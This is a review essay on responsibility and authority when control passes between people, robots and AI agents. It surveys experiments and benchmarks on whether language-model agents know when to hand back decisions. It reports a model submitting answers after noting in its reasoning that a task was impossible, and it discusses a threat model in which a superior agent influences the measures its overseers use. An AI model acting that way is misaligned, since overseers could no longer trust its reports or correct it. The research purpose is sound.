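Tracing links responsibility to an earlier choice. A drunk driver, for example, may be unable to drive safely at the time of a crash but is responsible for having chosen to drink. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend tracing to cases involving several people and a machine. A pilot normally defers to a collision-avoidance system in a split-second emergency. If the pilot could have checked the system beforehand but didn't, responsibility for a collision can trace back to that failure. If the pilot did everything required,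 responsibility may trace back to the people who designed or maintained the system.

A person can therefore answer for a decision that an agent took, but this need not be the person who would otherwise have made it, because the relevant reasons can be those of a designer or legislator rather than the operator. If the 80-degree rule reflects the site manager's reasons, and the manager understood what the rule would do, the manager answers for the takeover. Dana answers only for her own part, such as ignoring an earlier alert. If the robot takes over on its own initiative, its developers can answer for giving it that freedom, but they may be unable to account for the particular choice it made.

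Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues make tracing more demanding. People who make morally significant decisions about a system should know at the time that they are responsible for what it does because of those decisions, and investigators should later be able to find the human decisions behind any outcome. For a takeover, that would mean recording who set the threshold, what the sensor measured, when Dana learned that she had lost control, and when she learned that she had it back. They hold that only humans can be responsible, so a firm that lets the robot decide routing can't make it responsible for those decisions.

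In practice, people often blame whoever was nearest to an accident. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares this to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, except that a "moral crumple zone" protects the technology at the expense of its human operator. During the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a relief valve stuck open and the control room had no direct indicator of an important water level. The operators misread the situation and shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor. Within two weeks, a newspaper blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline, although the managers had known for weeks about the clogging problem that set it off.

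In 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its software had failed to recognise her, and the car's built-in emergency braking was disabled while Uber's software was driving. The local police chief suggested early on that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. The driver had been looking down, so she bore some responsibility, but Elish objects that blame concentrated on the driver when control was spread across many people and systems.

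This matters particularly when an agent hands back a decision. Under the American certification rules Elish describes, an autopilot is working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take control. If the pilot can't manage the situation it hands over, the pilot looks like the only part that failed. An agent that returned a decision to Dana seconds before the drums ignited would similarly leave her in charge when the fire started. Who held the decision when the harm occurred is therefore a poor guide to who should answer for it.

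Elish's evidence comes from a few famous accidents and mostly American press coverage, and it concerns public blame, not legal liability. It doesn't establish how often operators take unfair blame. Elish also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the mid-1980s. The press blamed the computer. By the time the story became public, months of inquiries had already found the manufacturer at fault.

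### Checking a claim to know more

Even people who accept the third premise need a reason to believe the second. Raz holds that nothing can be an authority unless the people subject to it can know that it meets the conditions for authority. In Viehoff's version of this requirement, people must be able to identify the expert more reliably than they can judge the matter themselves. If Dana is as bad at telling which robot to trust as at telling which aisle is safe, obeying a robot won't help her.

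How reliably Dana must pick the better of her two robots depends on how bad the other one is. Suppose she would choose the right route 70 per cent of the time on her own, and the better robot would choose it 90 per cent of the time. If the other robot is always wrong, she has to pick the better one at least 78 per cent of the time to do as well as she would alone. If the other robot is right half the time, she could pick between them at random and still be right 70 per cent of the time. Viehoff's condition is therefore too strict when the false expert is only mediocre.

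Dana can check the robot's results without having its skill. Viehoff points out that people who can't make shoes can still tell whether a pair fits, and people who disagree about medicine can agree that one doctor cures more patients than another. Moral judgement is harder to check, because people can only measure someone else's moral views against their own considered views. But Viehoff's account allows that if Dana repeatedly finds, after time to reflect, that she agrees with what the robot did in seconds, she has evidence that it judges better than she does under time pressure, which is a large part of what anyone justifying an emergency takeover has to assume.

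A simple sign of expertise, such as an agent's stated confidence, is a poor substitute for checking the expertise itself. Viehoff warns that if authority brings rewards, people will acquire the sign without the expertise, and those who obey whoever has the sign without understanding why it indicated expertise won't notice that it no longer does. If a team gave control to whichever agent reported the highest confidence, developers would have a reason to build agents that report high confidence.

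Track records are also least informative about rare events. An agent that gets 20 takeovers right in a row could still have an error rate of 14 per cent, since an agent with that error rate would have such a run about one time in twenty. An agent would need about 300 takeovers without a mistake, or 25 years at one a month, to show with the same confidence that its error rate is below 1 per cent.

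Even a long record of success may not predict how well an agent will handle a new kind of case. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies perfectly but was detecting snow in the background. Testing it on more pictures of the same kind would have improved its record without exposing the fault, which a single picture of a husky in the snow would have revealed. A warehouse could similarly test, for example, whether the robot can tell a harmless steam pipe from an overheating battery. But such tests cover only the conditions that someone thinks of, and Elish notes that most accidents combine circumstances that nobody anticipated.

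Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that judging an agent by its results stops working if the agent is vastly more capable than its overseers. Such an agent may change conditions so much that nobody can tell what would have happened without it, and it may be able to influence the measures people use to judge it. Looking for better measures may not help, because knowing whether a measure captures what matters may require the ability that the overseers lack.

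Rost contrasts this with central banks, which know more about monetary policy than the legislators who oversee them. Legislators can still see whether inflation is on target, question the bank's leaders and replace them. If one of these checks is weak, the others can make up for it. A vastly superior agent would weaken all of them together, because each depends on somebody being able to judge the agent's performance.

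This is a conceptual argument about a hypothetical superintelligence, and part of its conclusion is true by definition. Rost calls a capability gap "radical" once overseers can no longer evaluate the agent well enough to sustain the usual checks, so those checks must fail. The argument doesn't establish how capable an agent would have to be, or whether overseers could keep up with better tools. Rost suggests limiting such agents to areas where people can assess the outcomes. Aisle 7 only partly qualifies, because Dana sees only the result of the route the robot chose.

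## Experiments on human-robot and human-AI teams

Arguments about machine authority often rely on guesses about how people will react to it. Researchers have tested some of these guesses by giving a robot or an AI system authority over part of a task, then measuring the team's results and people's opinions. Many other experiments vary only the advice a person receives. These provide less evidence about transfers of control because the person keeps the final decision throughout.

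### Letting a robot allocate the work

Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues (2015), in *Decision-making authority, team efficiency and human worker satisfaction in mixed human–robot teams*, varied who decided which team member did which job. Each of 24 participants worked with a robot and a human assistant to build a Lego model from eight kits of parts. Both humans could fetch kits and build, but the robot could only fetch. Every participant worked under three arrangements for allocating jobs, in varying order. The robot always sequenced the jobs, so only the right to allocate them changed.

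| Who allocated the jobs | Planning time | Assembly time |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | 315 s | 582 s |
| The participant chose their own, the robot allocated the rest | 108 s | 564 s |
| The robot | 30 s | 520 s |

Giving the robot full authority cut planning time by about 90 per cent and assembly time by about 11 per cent. The reduction in assembly time was less consistent, with a modest average effect of roughly 0.45 standard deviations of the differences between each person's two rounds.

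Participants were more willing to work with the robot again when it allocated all the jobs than under either of the other arrangements (p < 0.001 for both). Gombolay and colleagues had expected people to be happiest when they could choose their own jobs. Participants didn't know their own times, so their preference was not simply for the faster arrangement. One participant called planning for three workers "a headache". Another said taking the thinking away from workers was "soul-sucking", and a few wanted the robot to allocate the jobs but let people override it.

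To check whether people would also be glad to leave the planning to another human, the researchers repeated the experiment with a human co-leader, who pretended to plan with pen and paper while the robot's scheduling program did the planning. Participants trusted this co-leader more than other participants had trusted the robot, and felt more appreciated. But on 16 of the 21 questions the researchers compared, the amount of authority affected people's opinions of the robot more than their opinions of the human. With a human co-leader, it significantly affected the answers to only two questions, both about how well the team had performed.

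The task suited a machine because allocating jobs under tight time limits is a hard calculation, and the program had figures for how long each worker took over each job. The participants had no special knowledge that the program lacked. They also planned each arrangement only once, and might have become faster with practice. Gombolay and colleagues cite earlier research in which veteran operators sometimes made better plans than optimisation programs. Dana's crew might object more strongly to a robot that ignored what they knew about the warehouse.

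### Dividing control of a single tool

Losing authority can feel quite different in a physical task. In *Fitts' List Revisited*, Mol, Prendergast and colleagues (2025) had 26 participants grind simulated damage off a surface with a tool mounted on a robot arm. The task had two functions, guiding the tool to the right place and pressing it down, and each participant tried all four ways of dividing them with the robot. Control was fixed within each condition, so neither the participant nor the robot took over or handed back a function partway through.

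The table gives medians. New damage is damage to areas that didn't need grinding, measured in points, up to 100 per pixel. Participants rated frustration from 0 to 100 and their own autonomy from 1 to 21.

| Guides the tool | Presses it down | Time | New damage | Frustration | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 110 s | 0 | 24 | 20.5 |
| Human | Robot | 113 s | 21 | 29 | 18.5 |
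| Robot | Human | 109 s | 12,368 | 66 | 6.5 |
| Robot | Robot | 91 s | 5,269 | 10 | 4.5 |

When the human guided and the robot pressed, they caused less new damage (p = 0.04) and participants were less frustrated (p = 0.004) than when the roles were swapped, though the work took about as long. This is consistent with Fitts's old list of human and machine strengths. But even the better arrangement was no faster than working by hand and did no less damage. Participants did find it less physically demanding and more useful than doing everything themselves.

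Participants gave up very little autonomy by letting the robot press, but a great deal by letting it guide. Their rankings agreed closely on autonomy (Kendall's W = 0.83, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings) but much less on new damage (W = 0.21). Mol and colleagues suggest that people experience choosing where to work as the real control over the task. If so, workers may feel they lose much more control by handing over one half of a job than the other.

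Participants did not always dislike arrangements that gave them little autonomy. When the robot did both jobs, they only watched for mistakes and pressed a button to stop them. They reported the least autonomy in this arrangement but rated it second for usefulness and satisfaction, and it spared them nearly all the physical effort. The results in the last row partly reflect how the researchers set up the robot, which they tuned to work close to the limits of human performance and programmed to make some errors for people to catch. The sessions were also short, and supervising a robot for a whole shift could be much more tedious. The autonomy scale was new and had not been fully validated.

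### Letting people choose their own part

In both experiments, someone divided the work before the job began. In *Dynamic Human-Robot Role Allocation through Entropy-Based Monitoring and LLM Reasoning*, Merlo, Lagomarsino and colleagues (2026) instead tested a robot that adapts to what the person chooses to do. Fourteen participants each assembled two figures from 14 flat Tangram pieces with the help of a robot arm. In one condition, participants could place whichever piece they liked and tell the robot what they wanted it to do. In the other, a screen assigned pieces to the participant and the robot.

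The adaptive robot calculates a score for each piece by multiplying several numbers, then takes the piece with the lowest score above zero. A score of zero rules a piece out, for instance because the person is already holding it. Pieces far from the person's hand have lower scores. A language model multiplies a piece's score by 0.01 if the person asks the robot to place it, and by 100 if the person wants to place it themselves. Suppose a distant piece has a score of 0.4 and a nearby one has a score of 1. The robot would normally take the distant piece, but if the person asks it to place the nearby one, that piece's score drops to 0.01 and the robot takes it instead.

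The design also includes a small pre-authorised takeover. If the system detects that the person has misplaced a piece, it multiplies the cost by 0.001, which makes correcting the mistake the robot's top priority. Merlo and colleagues demonstrated this with one expert user. In the main experiment, an experimenter identified people's actions by hand, so that experiment didn't test how ordinary users would react if the robot "corrected" something they had done right.

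Twelve of the 14 participants preferred to choose for themselves. They finished faster and spent less time idle (p < 0.001 for both), and they reported less frustration (p < 0.01), with no significant increase in mental demand. One participant preferred the assigned pieces and trusted that the robot had a strategy, despite not knowing what the strategy was.

The time saved is weak evidence for the value of free choice. In the assigned condition, the human and the robot always placed seven pieces each, at the robot's pace. People who could choose placed 8.7 on average. They may have finished sooner just because the human, the faster worker, did more of the work. Assigning the human nine pieces might also have saved time. The free condition also added voice commands, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of choosing one's own work from that of directing the robot.

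These results seem to conflict with those of Gombolay and colleagues, whose participants preferred to give up authority. But having authority involved much more work in that study. The Lego builders had to compare the speeds of three workers and commit to a plan, whereas Merlo's participants only had to pick up the next piece. People may be happy to let a machine plan for them but still resent it for choosing their next movement.

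### A rule for switching control

In some experiments, control can pass between the human and the robot many times during a task. *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots* (Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin, 2019) describes a system for robots that search disaster sites. The operator can steer with a joypad or let the robot navigate to a chosen point. Either the operator or the system's software can switch between these modes at any time.

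The software bases its decisions on the robot's progress. A route planner uses a map to calculate how fast the robot should be moving towards its goal, and the software subtracts the robot's actual speed from this. Because a brief delay doesn't justify a switch, it smooths the resulting error *e* over time:

E(*t*) = 0.06 × *e*(*t*) + 0.94 × E(*t* − 1)

The smoothed error gives each new reading a weight of 6 per cent and the previous smoothed value a weight of 94 per cent. The largest possible error is 0.1 metres per second. If a robot that was making perfect progress gets completely stuck, the smoothed error passes 0.07 metres per second after 20 readings.

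The first version of the software switched control whenever the error exceeded this value, which the researchers had chosen to match when operators in an earlier experiment switched control themselves. That version switched far too often. The final version uses fuzzy logic, which can treat an error as partly "medium" and partly "large". It switches control if the error is large, unless the robot is reversing, because a driver who is reversing is probably trying to get out of trouble.

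Under this rule, neither party has to estimate its own competence, which avoids the problem of an overconfident agent. However, the rule depends only on whether the current driver is doing badly. It works only if the other driver will do better and is willing to take over.

In the first experiment, 16 people drove a simulated robot through a maze and back. In one part, artificial sensor noise made the robot's own navigation worse. In another, the operator had to solve puzzles about rotated shapes. The experiment varied who had the right to switch control:

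| Who could switch control | Completion time | Workload (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Operator only | 419 s | 43.6 |
| Operator and software | 374 s | 33.2 |
| Software only | 392 s | 28.9 |

The arrangement accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in completion times that remained after allowing for stable differences between participants. But the same participants had produced the first row's data seven months earlier, so practice could explain some of the improvement. The software also made only 1.3 of the 13.6 switches in the average shared run, and none for four participants. That seems too few to save 45 seconds, although some operators said they felt able to neglect the robot because they knew the software would step in.

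The other two conditions took place in the same experiment, in an order that varied between participants, so the comparison is fairer. Letting both the operator and the software switch, instead of only the software, saved 18 seconds (p < 0.01) but gave the operator slightly more work.

### Conflict for control

In the second experiment, 12 people used a real robot to search offices in a university building for hazard signs and stuffed animals that stood in for disaster victims. Operators took 328 seconds on average when only they could switch control, compared with 366 when they had to steer throughout (p < 0.01). When the software could switch control too, the average was 350 seconds, which was not significantly different from either.

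Chiou and colleagues attribute the disappointing result to a conflict for control, in which the human and the machine keep overriding each other. For example, some operators steered towards a hazard sign to read it. The software's goal was still the middle of the room, so it classified the detour as poor driving and switched to automatic navigation. The operator then took control back, but the software could soon switch again. Its pause of a couple of seconds after every switch was too short to prevent this cycle.

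The number of switches fits this explanation. Control changed hands 15.1 times per run with the software active and 9.1 times when only the operator could switch. The software started 3.4 of the 15.1 switches and operators started the other 11.7, more than they made without it. Runs in which the software intervened more often also took longer (r = 0.68), but this doesn't show that the interventions slowed people down, because the software would also have intervened more with operators who were already struggling.

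The robot needed information about what the operator was trying to do, so *A Hierarchical Variable Autonomy Mixed-Initiative Framework for Human-Robot Teaming in Mobile Robotics* (Panagopoulos, Petousakis and colleagues, 2022) added two sources to the same software. A webcam estimates whether the operator is watching the screen from the angle of their head. A second program compares the robot's position and direction with a set of possible destinations to estimate which one the operator is heading for.

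The new rules have an order of priority, and the first one that applies determines what happens:

1. If the operator is looking away and the robot is driving itself, it keeps control.
2. If the operator is looking away while in manual control, and the robot is either moving or not exploring a point of interest, the robot takes over.
3. If the operator is exploring a point of interest in manual control, the robot leaves them alone.
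4. Otherwise, the old rule about progress applies.

The first rule prevents a handover to someone who isn't paying attention, such as the warehouse robot returning control of aisle 7 to Dana while she is on the phone. The third rule prevents the software from treating a person's curiosity as a sign of incompetence.

Thirteen participants searched a simulated disaster site once with each version of the software. Both versions had the same authority to switch control and differed only in the information they had about the operator.

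| Average per run | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts noted by experimenters | 9.9 | 4.8 |
| Conflicts reported by participants | 9.0 | 3.9 |
| Switches started by the software | 11.6 | 5.5 |
| All switches | 28.2 | 16.4 |
| Collisions | 1.23 | 0.23 |

All these reductions were statistically significant. Ten participants avoided collisions under the new rules, compared with five under the old ones. Panagopoulos and colleagues explain that operators often hit obstacles while struggling with the software in tight spaces. The new rules did not significantly reduce completion time or overall workload.

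The experiment tested both additions together, so it doesn't show how much each helped. The intent program also depends on knowing the likely destinations beforehand. If an operator stopped to inspect something not among them, the old rule could still interrupt. Panagopoulos and colleagues mention another approach, in which one party proposes a switch and control changes hands only if the other agrees. That would end the cycle of overriding, but it would fail in an emergency if the operator couldn't answer.

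### Who should pass cases to whom

*Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration* (Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment that varied who had the authority to delegate, rather than only adding advice. People and an AI system classified images, and the AI was more accurate when each worked alone. The AI could pass images to the person in one condition, and the person could pass images to the AI in another.

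When the AI delegated, the team did better than the AI alone, even if the people it delegated to were not very good at the task. When people delegated, they gained little from having the AI available. They sensibly tried to keep the images they could classify and pass on the rest, but they were poor at telling which ones those were. Fügener and colleagues call this a lack of metaknowledge, or knowledge of what one knows. People did not seem to dislike or distrust the AI.

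A made-up example shows how much a team's accuracy can depend on which cases the person keeps. Suppose an AI classifies 80 per cent of images correctly, whichever half of the set it gets, and a person classifies 70 per cent correctly. The person keeps half of the images. If she keeps the ones she is good at, she might get 95 per cent of them right, and the team's accuracy would be 87.5 per cent. If her choice is unrelated to her ability, she gets 70 per cent of them right, and the team's accuracy is 75 per cent. In the second case, the team would have been more accurate if the AI had classified everything, although the person's skill is the same in both cases.

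The AI was better at delegating because its confidence was a useful guide to its errors. An overconfident AI would keep images it should pass on and lose this advantage. The result supports giving the right to delegate to the better-calibrated party, which will not always be the AI. Learning-to-defer methods also estimate which cases the person will get right.

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) found in experiments that people were considerably more likely to delegate to an AI if they believed it would be correct. The effect was strongest in a grammar task and weakest in a task with questions about images, where people already delegated a lot. Knowing more about AI had no reliable effect on how much people delegated, but it may help them choose which cases to delegate. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025), a review of experiments, describes one in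 which users who knew more about AI delegated more consistently with their own assessments.

Trust can also make people more confident without improving their work. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) watched 20 professionals use a coding agent for 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company. The data didn't record who had left, so participants needed a substitute for that outcome. By default, the agent created one from the same variables it then used for prediction, which produced high but meaningless accuracy. Of the 15 participants who trained a model, 11 submitted one with this flaw.

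Participants who trusted AI more at the start were more confident in the result (a rank correlation of 0.68), but their work was no more complete or valid. Participants who understood their own solution well finished 30 per cent of the required work on average, compared with 76 per cent for those who understood it poorly. Those with more data-science expertise usually understood their solution better, but not if they let the agent do everything. One expert handed the work to three sub-agents and ran out of time before reviewing the result.

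Ma and colleagues observed how much participants delegated instead of assigning it, so those who delegated heavily may have differed in other ways. The correlations are also imprecise because the study had only 20 participants. Still, the study shows how someone can keep formal authority over an agent's work while losing the ability to judge it. These participants could have rejected the flawed model at any time, but most of them didn't know it was flawed.

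### Teams compared with their better member

A human-AI team can perform better than a person alone but worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) looked for this pattern across 106 experiments with 370 measured effects in their meta-analysis, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. They expressed each effect as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by their standard deviation.

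On average, human-AI teams did clearly better than people alone (g = 0.64). But they did worse than whichever party was better alone (g = −0.23, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.39 to −0.07). The result depended heavily on which party that was:

| Better party when working alone | Team compared with that party |
|---|---|
| Human | g = 0.46 |
| AI | g = −0.54 |

Two of the experiments illustrate the difference. In one, people identified birds in images with 81 per cent accuracy, the AI with 73 per cent, and the two together with 90 per cent. In the other, people recognised fake hotel reviews with 55 per cent accuracy, the AI with 73 per cent, and the two together with 69 per cent, which was better than people alone but worse than the AI alone.

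In their meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI overall may also be better at judging when to rely on it, while people who are worse may overrule it in the wrong cases. This fits Fügener and colleagues' findings on metaknowledge, but the meta-analysis compares different experiments and can't establish the cause.

The negative average is also weak evidence about transfers of authority, because in more than 95 per cent of the systems the AI gave some input and the human made the final decision. It applies mostly to people who receive advice, and it doesn't show that teams would also fall short if they assigned each case to either the human or the AI. Nor does it show that people should leave decisions to any AI that is more accurate on average. Most of these experiments measured performance on a fixed set of cases, whereas a supervisor may be there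 for rare cases outside that set.

The average effect also varied by task. It was negative when teams chose between options (g = −0.27) and positive when they created content (g = 0.19), though the second estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect. The experiments were published between 2020 and mid-2023, so most predate capable language-model agents. As AI systems improve, more tasks will fall into the second row of the table, where a human with the final say has tended to lower performance.

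### How long drivers need to resume control

People also need time to get ready before they take over a decision. Researchers have measured this most thoroughly in driving simulators, where a self-driving car prompts the driver to take control. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies and found that drivers took a little under three seconds on average to resume control.

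Drivers took longer to take over when they were holding a phone or another device, or doing something that required looking away from the road. They were faster when the situation was urgent, when they had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment, and when the request came as a sound or vibration instead of only a light. Many of the averages therefore come from drivers who had good reason to react quickly, some of whom had just practised.

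When the handover is not urgent, people take control more slowly and much less predictably. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers in a simulator to resume control when they felt ready. The median time was about 4.6 seconds for drivers who were only monitoring the car and about 6.1 seconds for those who were reading. A car that allowed only the median time would hand over control before half of its drivers were ready. Individual times ranged from about 2 to 26 seconds.

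*"Take over!"* (Gold, Damböck and colleagues, 2013) gave drivers either five or seven seconds before they would reach an obstacle. Those with five seconds decided sooner but generally responded less well. In *Transition to manual* (Merat, Jamson and colleagues, 2014), a simulator study, drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again. The time at which a driver touches the wheel is therefore a poor measure of whether the handover has succeeded.

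UN Regulation 157, which sets rules for cars that can keep to their lane without the driver's help, allows more time than most drivers in these studies needed to take the wheel. The car must keep driving while it asks the driver to take over. If the driver doesn't respond within ten seconds of the start of the request, the car may begin a minimum-risk manoeuvre, which usually means slowing to a stop. It may begin sooner if it has a severe fault.

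Ten seconds is more than three times the average in the meta-analysis, but it is less than the slowest drivers took in the unhurried experiment and about a quarter of the time drivers needed to steer steadily. The regulation partly makes up for this by specifying what the car does if the driver doesn't respond. Like the agents in the Electric Elves, the car first requests human control and acts alone if it gets no response in time, but its fallback is to stop, which requires much less competence than continuing to drive. A stationary car on a fast road can still be dangerous, and a driver who takes the wheel within ten seconds cancels the fallback whether or not they understand the traffic around them.

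## Tests of whether language-model agents know when to hand back a decision

A self-driving car prompts its driver to take over when it reaches a limit its designers set. An agent built on a large language model often has no such limit, so it has to judge for itself whether it can finish a task. Since 2025, several research groups have measured how well models do this.

### Three separate abilities

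An agent that hands back the right decisions has confidence estimates that match its success rate on average (calibration) and are higher for tasks it will solve than for tasks it will fail (discrimination). It also acts on those estimates.

An agent can have some of these abilities without the others. Suppose an agent can solve 50 of its 100 tasks. It earns 1 point for each success, loses 1 for each failure, and gets nothing for a task it hands back.

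| Agent | Confidence on the 50 it can solve | Confidence on the 50 it can't | Tasks it keeps | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated only | 50% | 50% | All | 0 |
| Discriminates, but overconfident | 95% | 80% | All | 0 |
| Good estimates, but ignores them | 100% | 0% | All | 0 |
| All three abilities | 100% | 0% | 50 | 50 |

A supervisor can correct overconfidence fairly easily. If the supervisor tells the overconfident agent to keep only tasks it rates above 90 per cent, the agent will earn 50 points. A threshold doesn't help an agent that gives every task the same rating, because the agent would keep either all the tasks or none of them.

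Researchers usually measure discrimination with AUROC, the probability that an agent gave a higher rating to a randomly chosen success than to a randomly chosen failure. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

### Predicting success

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 short programming tasks before trying it. Every model was overconfident, though most were better than chance at distinguishing tasks they would solve from tasks they would fail. More capable models were not generally better at making this distinction. Only the Claude family became both less overconfident and better at making it as its models became more capable.

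A second experiment offered models a series of nine contracts with the same payoffs as the example above, in dollars. Each model could solve about half of the tasks and saw the results of its earlier attempts. By the fifth offer, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half of the contracts, and its profit rose. It had become more selective, though no better at telling which tasks it could solve. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many contracts as before and made almost no profit.

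All the models made roughly the choices that would maximise expected utility given their estimates, so their main weakness here was the estimates themselves.

The third experiment used 499 longer software tasks and asked ten models for a new estimate after every step. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, because their confidence also gradually rose on tasks they were going to fail. Barkan and colleagues had expected the estimates to improve as the models learned more about each task, but only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. Models that reason at length before answering, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, did no better than the others. An agent that becomes more overconfident as it works is unlikely to hand back a task halfway through, even after running into trouble.

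Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested newer models on 100 harder software tasks. One copy of a model did the task and another estimated the chance of success before, during and after the work. These were the averages after the second copy had reviewed the finished work:

| Model | Predicted success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
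| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

Seeing the finished work did not help the models tell successes from failures. All three did this slightly better before the work began, although the differences could be due to chance. One model gave itself a 45 per cent chance of success on a task because it would need an exact setting name that it couldn't look up. After seeing a plausible patch, it raised the estimate to 82 per cent, but the patch failed.

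Confidence estimates made during the work fell as it progressed. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate was 58 per cent a quarter of the way through and 17 per cent three-quarters of the way through. But confidence fell about as much on successful attempts as on failed ones, so a rule to hand back work when confidence drops would have interrupted both.

Asking the reviewing copy to look for bugs before giving an estimate made it less overconfident. The share of failed patches that it rated at least 70 per cent likely to be correct fell from 72 to 45 per cent, while the price of a review roughly doubled. In one task, the ordinary reviewer gave a sensible-looking one-line change an 85 per cent chance of being correct. The bug-hunting reviewer traced the new data, found that a later function would drop it, and gave the change 25 per cent. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a reviewer that asks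 whether a patch is correct mostly looks for signs that it is.

For GPT-5.2-Codex, however, bug-hunting lowered confidence by about 12 points on failures and 11 on successes. A supervisor could get the same benefit simply by lowering the ordinary estimates. Confidence fell more on failures than on successes for Gemini 3 Pro (18 points against 5) and Claude Opus 4.5 (16 against 8). This suggests that these two models were finding real faults, but the sample was too small to be sure.

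Overconfidence persists in some later models. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) compared GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model, with two small ones, Tmax-9B and Qwen3.5-9B, on command-line tasks. GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 to 15 percentage points, Tmax-9B by 22 to 24, and Qwen3.5-9B by 38 to 41. On one task, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88 per cent chance of success. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

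The small models were also worse at recognising success afterwards. A random pick from 32 attempts at each task would have been successful 42 per cent of the time. The small models picked a successful attempt 54 and 55 per cent of the time, and GLM-5.2 did so 65 per cent of the time. This weakness is a problem for firms that save money by giving work to a small model first and having it pass on whatever it can't do.

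A step count can predict an agent's failure better than the agent's own stated confidence. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) reports tests of untrained Qwen2.5 agents in ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks. When the same agent tried the same task several times, its stated confidence had an AUROC of about 0.65, while the number of steps taken had one of 0.68 to 0.75.

Imperfect signals can still improve a handover. *LEASH* (2026) describes a system in which a weaker computer-use agent can pass tasks to a stronger one. Timing the handovers by uncertainty gave a success rate 4.2 points higher than shuffling the handover times, at 15 per cent lower cost. The benefit also depends on who receives the task. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) reports a test of code-writing models in which the senior model solved 54 of the 97 tasks that the junior model failed. Neither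 could solve the other 43, so escalating them would only have added expense.

### Noticing that information is missing

An agent may be able to do a task but lack a fact that only its user knows. In *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents notice this. They introduced three to five gaps into each of 300 software and database tasks, such as asking for the number of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". The agent could question a simulated human, which was another language model with a list of the missing facts. This model supplied a fact if the agent asked for it specifically, and otherwise replied that the question was irrelevant.

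When given all the facts at the start, the four models solved 75 to 89 per cent of tasks in at least one of three attempts. When they had to decide whether to ask, GPT-5.3-Codex solved 4 per cent, GPT-5.4 solved 9 per cent, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 20 per cent and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 24 per cent.

Part of this drop comes from the requirement to find every gap. If an agent has an even chance of noticing each of four gaps, independently, it will find all four in only 6 per cent of attempts, and will do so in at least one of three attempts on 18 per cent of tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about roughly half of the gaps. The pass rates therefore make its judgement look worse than that share does, though missing half of the gaps is still poor.

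The benchmark scores the questions separately:

precision = relevant questions / all questions asked
recall = gaps the agent asked about / all gaps
Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a task has five gaps. An agent that asks five questions and resolves four gaps has 80 per cent precision and recall, so its Ask-F1 is also 80 per cent. If it needs 50 questions to resolve the same four gaps, precision falls to 8 per cent and Ask-F1 to 14.5 per cent. The score treats every question as equally burdensome and every gap as equally important, which may not match a real user's priorities.

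The models had different weaknesses. Of the questions GPT-5.3-Codex asked, 56 per cent were relevant, but it asked so few that they covered only 18 per cent of the gaps. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote in its reasoning that a database task was impossible, then submitted an answer anyway.

Asking every question at the start would not have solved the problem, because most gaps became visible only during the work. When Claude Opus 4.6 could read a database task but not inspect the database, it asked about 11 per cent of the gaps, compared with 61 per cent when it could do both.

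Newer models do far better. By December 2026, the leaderboard for Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* listed scores of 80 for Muse Wonder 1.0, 77 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 65 for GPT-6 Astra. Claude Opus 4.6 has 38 on the same leaderboard, higher than in the original paper, so the leaderboard scores are not directly comparable with the paper's. Earlier models could mostly do the tasks when given full information, so much of the improvement probably comes from being better at asking for what is missing. But two-thirds of the tasks are public, and developers may have trained on them or on similar ones.

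Trinh and colleagues showed that such training can work. They trained Qwen3 32B with a reward of 0.3 for each question that found a gap and a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end, the model also received a reward equal to the share of gaps it had found. In a task with four gaps, a successful question earns 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55, so asking a question raises the expected reward if it has more than about a 15 per cent chance of finding a new gap.

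The model completed more tasks and asked better questions, even though the reward did not include task completion. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on software tasks, and vice versa. This suggests that it learned a general ability to notice missing information, although each test used only 30 tasks.

### Handing back too much

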